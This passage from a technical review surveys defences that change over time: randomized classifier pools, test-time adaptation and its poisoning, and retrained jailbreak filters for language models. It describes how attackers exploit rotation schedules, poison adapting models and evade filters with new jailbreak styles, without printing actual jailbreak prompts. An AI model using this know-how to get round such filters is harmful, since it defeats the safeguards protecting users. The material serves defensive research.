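| SPSA (query-based) | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 70.1% |

The first version had low accuracy on images altered by projected gradient descent because it sent almost all of them to models without adversarial training. Making version 2.0 more likely to treat an image as adversarial raised its accuracy on these altered images from 28.2 to 52.0 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images to 79.4 per cent.

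Only the SPSA attack queried Morphence itself. For the other three, the attacker used white-box access to the base model to make adversarial images, then transferred them to the pool. The large gain against Carlini–Wagner therefore shows that those images transferred poorly, but it doesn't show how well the pool would resist an attacker who knew its weights.

Amich and colleagues measured transfer between pairs of models in pools of four, all trained without adversarial training. When they retrained the models on the same CIFAR-10 data, an image made with the fast gradient sign method that fooled one model also fooled another 95 per cent of the time. Retraining on different versions of the data reduced this to 86 per cent. By the formula above, an attacker facing a random choice among four such models would succeed 90 per cent of the time instead of 96 per cent.

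They also tested the replacement step by making SPSA images against the first pool and resubmitting the successful ones to the next four pools. About 87 per cent of these images stopped working on MNIST, but only 21 per cent did on CIFAR-10, even though every model had been replaced. All the pools came from one base model, which probably helped the attacks survive.

### Whether random choice can beat the best classifier

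The experiments leave open whether choosing among classifiers at random can in principle do better than using the best one. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot and colleagues argue that it can. They model the problem as a game between a defender who picks a classifier and an attacker who alters inputs. If neither side may randomise, the game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever the two sides choose, at least one would want to change its choice. They conclude that no deterministic classifier is the most robust against every possible attack, and that for any deterministic defence, some mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. They also devised a method, based on these results, for building a robust randomised classifier.

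Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) later reported, in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, that existing methods for building such mixtures had turned out to be more vulnerable than their designers claimed. They did prove a modest guarantee, that a mixture's error rate under attack never exceeds that of its worst member. Averaging the members' outputs gives no such guarantee, and they constructed an example in which the averaged classifier is less robust than either of the two it combines.

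Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out exactly when a mixture helps. They name the key quantity after matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to guess which side of a coin the other has chosen. For a given image, it is the share of classifiers that the attacker could fool individually minus the largest share that a single altered image could fool at once. Averaged over all images, this gives

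error of the mixture = average error of its members − average matching-pennies gap

where "error" means the error rate under the best attack. Suppose two classifiers have error rates of 40 and 50 per cent and the defender uses each half the time. Their average is 45 per cent, so the gap has to exceed 5 points before the mixture beats the better classifier alone. High transfer shrinks the gap, because a single altered image then fools most of the classifiers together.

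In one example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the best straight-line classifier has an error rate of 1/3, and an equal mixture of two such classifiers has an error rate of 1/4. But they also prove that when there are only two classes, for any random classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust. If the random classifier chooses among several classifiers, the deterministic one is a weighted vote of those same classifiers. The two results are compatible because the first compares the mixture with its members, while the second allows the defender to use a more complicated classifier than any of them.

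*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) shows that the second result fails with more than two classes. Its example has five equally common images, each from a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can alter any two neighbours until they become identical, but can't do this to images further apart. A deterministic classifier has to give the shared version one label, so it can't protect both neighbours. It can therefore protect at most two of the five images, which makes its error rate at least 3/5. A random classifier can give either neighbour's label with even odds, which lowers the error rate to 1/2. In other constructions, randomising lowers the error rate by close to 50 percentage points.

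*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) presents a general way to remove a classifier's randomness while keeping its performance. Engineers draw several sets of random numbers in advance, run the classifier with each and take a majority vote. This works when the correct label has a clear majority, but in the ring example the correct label never gets more than half the votes.

All these error rates are long-run averages. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that the problem is different when an attacker can try several times and needs to succeed only once. In the ring, such an attacker would eventually fool the random classifier on all five images, but would never fool the deterministic classifier on two of them. The random classifier is therefore worse against repeated attempts, even though its average error rate is lower.

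### Leaked models and known schedules

Replacing a model after its weights leak is only useful if the new model doesn't share the old one's mistakes. Song and colleagues' experiments in effect test this, since their attacker starts with the stolen factory model. On CIFAR-10, 17 per cent of attacks transferred to a separately trained model, whereas in Amich and colleagues' test 79 per cent still worked after a change of pool. The two studies used different attacks and allowed different attack sizes, so these figures can't establish which replacement method is better. Song and colleagues did compare methods on MNIST, where voting among models trained from scratch stopped nearly all attacks and voting among noisy copies stopped fewer. The extra time needed to train models from scratch may therefore be worthwhile after a leak.

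A low transfer rate also gives less protection against an attacker with many images. Someone with the leaked weights can prepare adversarial images offline and try each one on the replacement model. If each image had a 13 per cent chance of working, as in the MNIST test of Morphence, and the chances were independent, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one of ten worked. The attacker could then reuse that image until the next replacement.

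How soon that comes depends on how quickly the operator can train models. Amich and colleagues require that the stock of pools never run out:

K × Q × T_q > T_n

where K is the number of pools in stock, Q the number of queries each pool serves, T_q the time per query and T_n the time needed to make a new pool. If a pool takes an hour to make, the service answers ten queries a second and it has one pool in reserve, each pool has to serve at least 36,000 queries. A larger stock allows faster replacement for a while, but in the long run the service can't use pools faster than it makes them.

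The test-set attack needs far fewer queries than that. Morphence-2.0 misclassified about one ordinary CIFAR-10 image in six, so an attacker would typically find a mistake within the first few queries to a new pool. An attacker who knew the schedule could search just after each replacement and reuse the result until the next one. If a search took 50 queries and the attacker sent all 1,000 that a pool served, the other 950 would succeed. Other users' queries would count towards the 1,000 and leave the attacker less time.

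Some recent work on power grids considers attackers who learn how a defence behaves. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) combines the decisions of several neural networks to detect falsified data, because an attacker can learn to evade a single fixed detector by probing it. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) instead changes the electrical properties of the grid's lines. If the operator makes the same adjustment whenever similar conditions return, an adaptive attacker can exploit the repetition. The paper trains a generative model to propose several adjustments that balance security and operating cost well, so that the operator can vary them. It reports that this variety makes attackers less effective. The same approach is harder with classifiers, because models that are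 equally accurate on ordinary images may share the mistakes an attacker has found.

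## Updating a model's weights on the inputs it receives

Test-time adaptation continues to train the deployed model on the inputs users send, whereas an operator who rotates models has to train every replacement on labelled data. Users don't supply the correct answers, so the system can't calculate the usual loss. It needs a substitute loss that it can compute from the inputs alone and that tends to fall as the model gets more accurate.

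Researchers developed these methods for natural changes in the data, such as blur, noise or fog in photographs. Some later tried them against attackers, who can also send inputs designed to make the training go wrong.

### A second task with free labels

In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave an image classifier a second task for which the system can make its own labels. The system rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to identify the angle.

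The network is shaped like a Y. The lower layers extract features, which then go to two branches, one for naming the object and one for naming the angle. Engineers train both branches together on labelled images before deployment. When a new image arrives, the system does the following:

1. It makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image and rotates them.
2. It measures the network's loss on the rotation task and adjusts the shared lower layers to reduce it.
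3. It classifies the image using the adjusted layers and the original object branch.

The standard version takes ten adjustment steps for each image and then discards the result, so the model stays the same from one image to the next. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the change, so each answer depends on every earlier input.

Sun and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five severity levels. Compared with the same two-branch network left unchanged, the online version often cut the error rate by more than 10 percentage points and never raised it by more than 0.2 points. On damaged ImageNet photographs, its accuracy was still rising after 50,000 images.

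Learning to recognise rotation helps only if the same weight updates also improve classification. Sun and colleagues show that, for a simplified model, this happens when the gradients of the two losses are correlated, which roughly means that similar changes to the weights reduce both losses. In a test on video frames, the updates raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5 to 22.4 per cent but made no difference for aeroplanes, perhaps because an aeroplane can appear at almost any angle.

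### Making the model more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, did without a second task. Their method can adapt an ordinary trained classifier, provided that it has suitable normalisation layers. It lowers the entropy of the classifier's predictions, a measure of uncertainty defined as

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. Suppose a model gives an image a probability of 0.6 of being a cat and 0.4 of being a dog. The entropy is 0.67 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If an update changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy falls to 0.50 nats. It falls by the same amount whether the animal is a cat or a dog, because the correct label doesn't appear in the formula.

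Tent updates a classifier to minimise the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident, because more confident predictions on damaged images are more often right. With a single image, the classifier could minimise entropy by giving all the probability to the class it already ranked highest. Tent therefore works on batches of 64 or 128 images and changes only a few parameters that the whole batch shares.

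These parameters are in the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. Each one turns a value x into

x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

Tent recalculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from each batch. It adjusts the scale γ and shift β by gradient descent to lower the entropy, and keeps the new values for the next batch. The scales and shifts together make up less than 1 per cent of the network's parameters.

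On the most severely damaged CIFAR-10-C images, Tent cut the error rate from 40.8 to 14.3 per cent. Recalculating μ and σ alone cut it to 17.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from recalculation rather than from lowering entropy. On ImageNet-C, the equivalent set of damaged ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 49.9 per cent with recalculation alone and 44.0 per cent with Tent.

Tent increased the error rate when the model was already wrong too often. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3 per cent of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8 per cent. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, notes that adapting on high-entropy inputs can reduce accuracy and that errors may accumulate as the model keeps learning from its own predictions.

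This also makes minimising entropy a poor defence against the test-set attack. If an attacker finds an image that the model misclassifies and sends it repeatedly, Tent trains on each copy, which tends to make the model more confident in the mistake. The memorisation defence instead uses repetition as a reason to abstain.

### Dent and the last move

*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a defence called Dent, short for "defensive entropy minimisation". An attacker usually tries to push an image across the model's decision boundary. Lowering entropy moves predictions away from the boundary, so Dent updates the normalisation parameters on every batch, for up to about 40 steps, before giving its final answer. It can also blur the image, choosing the amount of blur that lowers entropy.

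Wang and colleagues argue that this gives the defender the last move, because the attacker calculates a gradient from the model before it changes again in response to the altered image. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8, Dent raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 59.5 to 74.7 per cent. A version with separate parameters for each image reached 82.3 per cent.

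However, updating the model after the attacker submits an input helps less if the attacker can predict the update. The input, the model and any earlier updates fully determine Dent's update, so an attacker with white-box access can run it privately and keep altering the image until the updated model misclassifies it.

Wang and colleagues' tests of Dent show how much the choice of attack can matter. In one, they prepared altered images against the original model and submitted only the finished versions, expecting that this would prevent Dent from updating during the search. They also ran the attack against Dent as it updated.

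| Classifier and limit | Original model, attacked directly | Dent, images prepared on the original | Dent, attacked as it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, limit of 1.5 | 11.6% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| Adversarial training, limit of 8 | 42.0% | 50.0% | 50.4% |

When the attack partly accounted for the updates, the ordinary classifier lost most of its apparent protection, while the adversarially trained classifier kept a gain of about eight points. The second result is more encouraging, but these attacks still used the out-of-date gradients that Dent is designed to produce, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker calculated the effect of the next update.

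Dent also resets its parameters after every batch, so an attacker who controls a whole batch can resend it and get the same answers. If the batch includes other users' images, the answers may change. Wang and colleagues tested an extreme case, with one altered image among 15 ordinary ones, and found that Dent still generally helped, possibly because the altered image had the highest entropy and so dominated the update.

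The Dent paper left open when such a defence should reset, and warned that one allowed to drift might be hard to certify or deploy. Evan Shelhamer, who worked on both Tent and Dent, later co-wrote an evaluation with Croce and colleagues, which found that nine adaptive defences, not including Dent, gave no significant improvement over static ones.

### Defences that wait for the whole batch

A transductive defence receives a batch of test inputs before it makes a prediction for any of them. Dent does this in a limited way, and other designs train on the labelled data and the new inputs together. Croce and colleagues point to a complementary analysis of such defences, including Dent, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Jiefeng Chen and others, 2022).

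To test a transductive defence properly, an attacker must work out which model the defence would produce from each batch they consider sending, then count that model's mistakes on the batch. Inputs that fool the original model may not fool the updated one, so an attack that ignores the update can make the defence look stronger than it is.

Rejectron, by Goldwasser and colleagues, uses the batch of test inputs to decide which ones to abstain on. Its guarantee covers any test inputs the attacker chooses.

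A simple example shows why the batch matters. Suppose inputs are points on a line, the positive ones all lie in a single interval, and every training example is negative. The positive interval could lie in any gap between training examples. If a thousand test inputs fall in one gap, labelling them all negative risks a thousand mistakes, so the system should abstain there. If only two fall in a gap, it can label them negative and make at most two mistakes. Without the batch, the system wouldn't know how many test inputs fall in each gap.

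The guarantee limits wrong answers, but the system may have to abstain on a large share of the traffic. If P is the distribution of training inputs and Q that of the inputs in use, Goldwasser and colleagues show that

abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q

The total variation distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For example, suppose the system abstains on 2 per cent of ordinary inputs, and attackers supply 30 per cent of its traffic using inputs that never occur in P. The distance is 0.3, so the overall abstention rate could be as high as 32 per cent. If all the traffic is unlike the training data, the system may abstain on everything.

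It also takes more data than ordinary learning. When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n the number of training examples. Here the bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

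The guarantee also weakens if no classifier in the chosen family is perfect. If the best one has an error rate of η on both training and test inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below √η. If η is 1 per cent, for example, the limit is about 10 per cent, ignoring constant factors.

Waiting for a batch is also impractical when users need immediate answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an operator could still run the method afterwards, for instance to check each day's images for offensive material that an earlier filter missed. They warn against using it when the training data under-represents a group of people, because most of the abstentions could fall on that group.

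One small experiment used a classifier trained on handwritten lower-case letters and a test set filled with repeated copies of images that the classifier got wrong. A variant of Rejectron that needs no training labels was highly accurate on the inputs it answered and mostly abstained on the repeated images. In a second experiment, it mostly abstained on capital letters, which were not in the training data.

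### How one user's inputs affect everyone else

When a deployed model learns from its users' inputs, an attacker can harm other users without altering their inputs. With Tent, the attacker's images can distort the μ and σ of the batch they share with other users' images. They can also shift γ and β, which affects later batches.

An invented example shows the first effect. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across honest images. An attacker supplies a tenth of the batch, using images in which that feature is 5. The batch mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 1.77. The first part of the normalisation then changes the values of two honest images from 1 and −1 to 0.28 and −0.85. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.13, which may make the two images harder for later layers to distinguish.

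*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) tests attacks on four methods that keep their updates. The attacker knew which method the service used but couldn't see its weights or its answers. For three of the methods, the attacker trained a substitute network and designed images to produce a high loss on it, expecting them to have the same effect on the target model. Each pixel value could differ from the original by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, four times the usual limit.

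The fourth method, DUA, only keeps a running average of μ and σ, so adding random noise to ordinary images was enough to attack it. RPL works like Tent but treats the model's predicted class as a label and uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

| Method | Hostile images sent | Images used to measure the effect | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | 100 | CIFAR-10, blurred | 36.9 points |
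| DUA | 10 | CIFAR-100, undamaged | 34.4 points |
| Tent | 8,000 | CIFAR-10, fog | 12.5 points |
| RPL | 8,000 | CIFAR-10, fog | 7.7 points |

The networks and test images differ, so the table doesn't give an exact ranking. DUA's fall from 76.20 to 41.83 per cent is the most striking result, and its settings help to explain it. DUA gives each new image a weight that starts at nearly 10 per cent and declines towards 0.5 per cent. By the tenth image, about 55 per cent of the running average comes from those ten images and the rest from the training data. After several hundred images, another ten would contribute only about 5 per cent.

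Recent inputs also affect DUA more than earlier ones, which allows it to recover from an attack. Without adaptation, a CIFAR-10 network was 58.1 per cent accurate on blurred images. When Cong and colleagues sent 500 hostile images followed by 500 clean ones, accuracy ended at 66.2 per cent, about as high as after a much smaller attack. When they sent the clean images first, it ended at 44.4 per cent, well below the unadapted network's accuracy. Good data received before an attack therefore gave little protection. Test-time training had a similar problem. Its accuracy rose by 8.5 points after 5,000 clean images, then fell by 22.6 points after 100 hostile ones.

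A model can recover only if the attacker stops. When hostile images made up about a fifth of the images Tent received, its accuracy fell by 2.9 points on undamaged images and 11.6 points on low-contrast ones. Tent learned faster than RPL and benefited more from clean images, but it was also more vulnerable to hostile ones.

Cong and colleagues tried four protections for test-time training. Compressing the images, randomly resizing them and reducing their number of colours all failed. Adversarial training prevented the hostile images from lowering accuracy any further, but it made the model less accurate from the start, and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long.

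### Attackers who see only their own queries

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier studies gave attackers too much freedom. In DIA, an attack by Tong Wu and others, for example, the attacker knows the model's current weights and sees the other users' images in the batch. Su and colleagues also object that Cong and colleagues' attacker sends all the hostile images before normal use begins. Cong and colleagues' main results do use this order, but they also tested mixed traffic.

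In Su and colleagues' own set-up, the attacker knows the model's original weights but not its current ones, and sees only the answers to their own queries. The hostile images arrive among those of honest users. Su and colleagues adapted the two earlier attacks to these rules and added two of their own:

- The high-entropy attack makes the model spread its probability evenly over all the wrong classes, which produces large updates.
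- The low-entropy attack makes the model confident in a wrong class, and spreads the wrong labels across classes so that the model doesn't simply learn to favour one.

Both attacks keep the network's internal activations close to those for ordinary images, so that the damage carries over to honest users. The table shows the error rate on honest users' images from CIFAR-10-C. A model that never adapted misclassified 43.8 per cent of them.

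| Method | No attack | DIA | Cong and colleagues | Low-entropy | High-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

The earlier attacks did much less damage under these rules, except against Tent. The new attacks made Tent and RPL worse than a model that never adapted. EATA ignores high-entropy inputs, which protected it better against the high-entropy attack than against the low-entropy one.

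Hostile updates hardly affected CoTTA and ROID, because both average the model's weights over time, which limits the effect of any one update. In Su and colleagues' test of averaging, each update contributed 0.1 per cent to the average, so ten hostile updates in a row could move it only about 1 per cent of the way towards the corrupted weights.

CoTTA and ROID were less secure on ImageNet-C. When the hostile images arrived in a concentrated burst, an older attack that pushes each image away from its correct label raised CoTTA's error rate from 62.5 to 72.4 per cent and ROID's from 50.4 to 59.8 per cent. Su and colleagues' attacks harmed these two methods less, although their high-entropy attack produced the highest average error rate across the four methods tested. Averaging weights therefore reduces the risk by an amount that depends on the data and the attack.

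Tent sometimes failed without any attacker. On CIFAR-100-C, its error rate reached 60.3 per cent as the type of image corruption changed, compared with 46.2 per cent for a model that never adapted. One of the attacks lowered Tent's error rate to 33.9 per cent. A rise in errors on a service that uses Tent is therefore not good evidence of poisoning, and operators might also miss an attack that did no visible harm.

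Su and colleagues then added protections to a simple entropy-lowering method, one after another. Learning only from predictions with very low entropy (roughly, those made with 98 per cent confidence) cut the error rate under the high-entropy attack from 73.9 to 35.9 per cent. Under the low-entropy attack, the error rate fell only from 54.1 to 46.2 per cent, because those images make the model confident. Requiring the model to give consistent answers to altered copies of each image reduced both error rates to 24 per cent or less, and averaging the weights reduced them to about 20 per cent.

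Su and colleagues' experiments also bear on Goodfellow's hope that updating a model could make leaked weights go out of date. The attacker started with the original weights and trained a copy to match the live model's answers to the attacker's queries. Against Tent, the low-entropy attack produced an error rate of 38.1 per cent with only the original weights, 54.1 per cent with the updated copy and 56.8 per cent with full access to the current weights. The original weights had become less useful, but the attacker recovered most of the difference by using the live model's answers.

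Averaging the weights makes the model change more slowly, which is likely to help an attacker who has a leaked copy of them. A model that changes slowly is harder to poison, but the leaked weights stay accurate for longer, and the model's existing mistakes probably last longer too. Faster updates would make the attacker's information go out of date sooner but would also give each hostile input more influence.

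## Retraining jailbreak filters from live traffic

A company that runs a language model can leave the model unchanged and update only the filter that screens prompts and sometimes answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. When somebody finds one, engineers retrain the filter, which is usually much smaller than the model.

The main reason for retraining a filter instead of the main model is cost. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out that retraining a leading language model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Engineers can retrain a filter every week. Leaving the main model unchanged also avoids making it worse at ordinary tasks, and if an update goes wrong, engineers can go back to the previous filter.

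Retraining the filter makes the system dynamic even though the language model's weights stay the same. If the filter never changes either, the system is a fixed model.

### Learning from one example

Attackers had publicly broken many supposedly robust defences within hours of their release, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block others of the same kind. Its experiment assumed that a developer could recognise a harmful answer after sending it but not in time to stop it, for instance because a thorough check takes too long.

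The researchers used six published jailbreak strategies and three language models: GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B. The same filter, Llama-Guard-2-8B, screened the prompts for all three. They showed each defence a few successful jailbreaks, then tested it on new ones. Some applied the same strategies to different harmful requests. Others used modified strategies, since a real attacker would probably change tactics after an update.

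One example is very little to train on, so Peng and colleagues had another language model write variations on it, a step they call proliferation. The model first summarised the strategy in the example, then tried to apply it to other harmful requests. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy, though some of the results were poor imitations. The researchers combined these with harmless prompts and compared five ways of using them:

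- Guard fine-tuning trains the filter further on the examples.
- The regex method has a language model write text patterns, and blocks any prompt that matches one.
- The embedding method converts prompts into lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on those.
- The few-shot method leaves the filter's weights alone and shows it the five known jailbreaks most similar to the prompt it is checking.
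- The defence-prompt method adds a reminder of the rules to the user's prompt before passing it to the main model.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks using the same strategies more than 240-fold, and that of attacks using the modified ones more than 15-fold. The regex method also cut the success rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but it lost much more of its effect on the modified ones.

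The generated variations accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the filter on copies of the single example, attacks succeeded about 12 per cent of the time, averaged over both kinds of test. When they made 1,000 attempts to generate variations for each strategy, the rate was about 1.3 per cent. Even at that rate, an attacker who made 100 attacks would have a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attacks were independent.

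All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Guard fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, which Peng and colleagues plot without giving an exact figure. They set the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data the same as before the update, so the fall in successful attacks didn't come simply from blocking more requests of every kind.

The test of harmless requests was fairly easy, however. It used a version of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, from which moderation tools had removed inappropriate content. This version probably contained few of the harmless questions that a filter is most likely to block, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. The updated filter had also trained on other WildChat prompts, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped it.

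They don't recommend relying on rapid response alone where a single harmful answer could cause serious damage. Rapid response suits cases where an attacker needs many answers, or where people usually try a jailbreak on minor requests first, because the developer then has time to react.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of an update at one point in time. Piet and colleagues tracked a filter's performance over ten months, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained the filter on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

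They then tried retraining the filter every week without any new human labels:

1. The current filter labels each of the week's prompts as a jailbreak or harmless.
2. The system treats those labels as correct and adds the prompts to all its earlier training data.
3. It trains a new filter on the enlarged collection and uses it for the following week.

Weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks the filter missed from about 4 to 0.3 per cent, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt, instead of the filter's own labels, did no better. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly. Each week's jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the filter to label nearly all of them correctly, so it could learn their new features before they became common.

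The researchers reconstructed most of this history. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten, partly according to total votes and partly according to how quickly each was gaining votes, to imitate novice and experienced users. All 3,000 were made by combining 76 templates with many harmful requests. The same templates recur for months, so a filter that learned to recognise one would keep catching it. Real jailbreaks may have changed faster.

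The filter learns from its own predictions, as Tent does, and can reinforce its own mistakes. If it labels a new jailbreak harmless, the next version trains on that label. This happened to some extent when Piet and colleagues started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a filter that never changed caught 98.0 per cent of jailbreaks. A filter that retrained on its own labels caught 97.5 per cent when it retrained weekly and 96.7 per cent when it retrained monthly. With correct labels, the weekly version caught 99.8 per cent.

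False alarms could cause more trouble on a real service than in the study's dataset, where about one prompt in six is a jailbreak. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and one in a thousand is a jailbreak. A filter that catches 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts would flag 997 jailbreaks and 999 harmless prompts. About half of the prompts it labelled as jailbreaks for the next round of training would be harmless. In the study's dataset, the share would be about 0.5 per cent.

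Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either don't know about the filter or don't design prompts to evade it. Their results are good evidence that a filter can keep up with changes in the jailbreaks people share, but little evidence about an attacker who probes the filter, finds a mistake and exploits it before the next weekly update.

### Detecting jailbreaks that look new

Weekly self-labelling fails if a new kind of jailbreak looks nothing like the old ones. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained filter on prompts from two automated attacks absent from its training data. It caught only 10 per cent of the prompts that had produced harmful answers in one attack, and 14 per cent in the other.

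Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, that detects jailbreaks by their effects. It starts with a prompt that has led to a harmful answer and separates the reusable part from the particular request. It then tests whether the reusable part also makes a small language model comply with ten other kinds of harmful request. It caught 51 and 79 per cent of the same prompts, but did worse than the retrained filter on familiar jailbreaks. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it missed 4.1 per cent of the successful ones, while the filter missed 0.2 per cent of all jailbreaks. They suggest using active monitoring to find possible jailbreaks for human analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the filter's training data.

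A system can also update whenever it receives an unusual prompt. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built such a filter on GPT-2, an old language model with only 137 million parameters. It converts each prompt into a list of features, f, and calculates how far this is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data:

d_c = √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

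Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to differences in directions where ordinary prompts vary widely. With one feature, a prompt 6 units from the average has a distance of 3 if the standard deviation is 2, and 12 if it is 0.5. The system flags prompts far from both averages, then uses them to train a small set of added weights.

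Yang and colleagues simulated ten waves of jailbreaks, each of a different type. They trained the filter on flagged prompts one at a time and tested it after each update on 50 others of the same type. It took a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate, compared with four for Llama Guard, a larger filter from Meta. They also checked whether the filter still classified ordinary prompts correctly, using the F1 score:

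F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe prompts the filter catches, FP the number of safe prompts it wrongly flags, and FN the number of unsafe prompts it misses. A perfect filter scores 100 per cent. The score stayed at about 85 per cent during the updates, but was 80 per cent when the researchers retrained all the weights instead of the small added set.

The speed of adaptation is less impressive than it sounds, because every prompt used for the updates was a jailbreak that the system had already flagged correctly. On a live service, some unusual prompts would be harmless, such as a question in a language missing from the training data. A filter that learned to block everything unusual would score perfectly on the held-out jailbreaks and might still do well on ordinary prompts, so the simulation can't show how the filter would treat honest users with unusual requests.

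### Sangfor's production system

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the Chinese company Sangfor has updated while it was in commercial use. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the figures come from the company. The filter has 1.7 billion parameters, and the first version in the study went into service on 30 March 2026.

Sangfor looks for two kinds of failure. In one, a new jailbreak technique disguises a familiar type of harmful request. In the other, an ordinary-looking request concerns a kind of harm that the filter never learned about. Staff learn of failures from customers, internal testing and published research. The system also searches live traffic for groups of conversations unlike its training data, and passes a group to staff once it contains at least 30. An update then proceeds as follows:

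1. Staff confirm the problem, describe it and supply at least 30 examples.
2. Several language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new type of harm, the harmless ones deal with the same subject, so that the filter can't simply block the subject.
3. The system checks the labels, then has the current filter classify each example eight times. It keeps every example that the filter ever gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones.
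4. It trains a new filter from the original base model, using the examples it has kept from this and all earlier rounds.
5. It puts the new filter into service if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and hasn't fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise the system trains it further or generates new data. After two failures, staff take over.

The third step corrects the filter according to whether it misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. The original filter caught only 43 per cent of harmful requests about gambling. With role-play prompts, it caught 97 per cent of harmful requests but blocked 67 per cent of harmless ones. After the updates, it caught about 98 to 99 per cent of harmful requests in each case and blocked less than 2 per cent of harmless ones, so retraining can help honest users as well as stop attackers.

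Ming and colleagues followed six rounds of updates. The table lists the filter's F1 score on each new threat, in the order Sangfor dealt with them.

| Threat | Original filter | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in archaic language | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
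| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Jailbreaks in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each update solved the problem it targeted, and the gains lasted through the later rounds. But before Sangfor dealt with a threat directly, updates for other threats raised the score on it by only 3 to 11 points. An attacker with a new technique would therefore have found the fifth version of the filter only slightly harder to fool than the first.

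On six public tests of general filtering, the final version scored slightly higher than the original on five and 0.2 points lower on the sixth. It also scored 92 to 97 on reproductions of three published attacks, which is useful because Sangfor's staff had helped assemble the main test sets. It did much better on the new threats than larger filters from other companies, but those filters had not been trained on Sangfor's examples.

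A round took about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the problem and prepare examples, five to generate data, three to check it and six to train the filter. Two of the six rounds needed extra training, which brought them to 24 hours. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language that the data-generating models had little training in.

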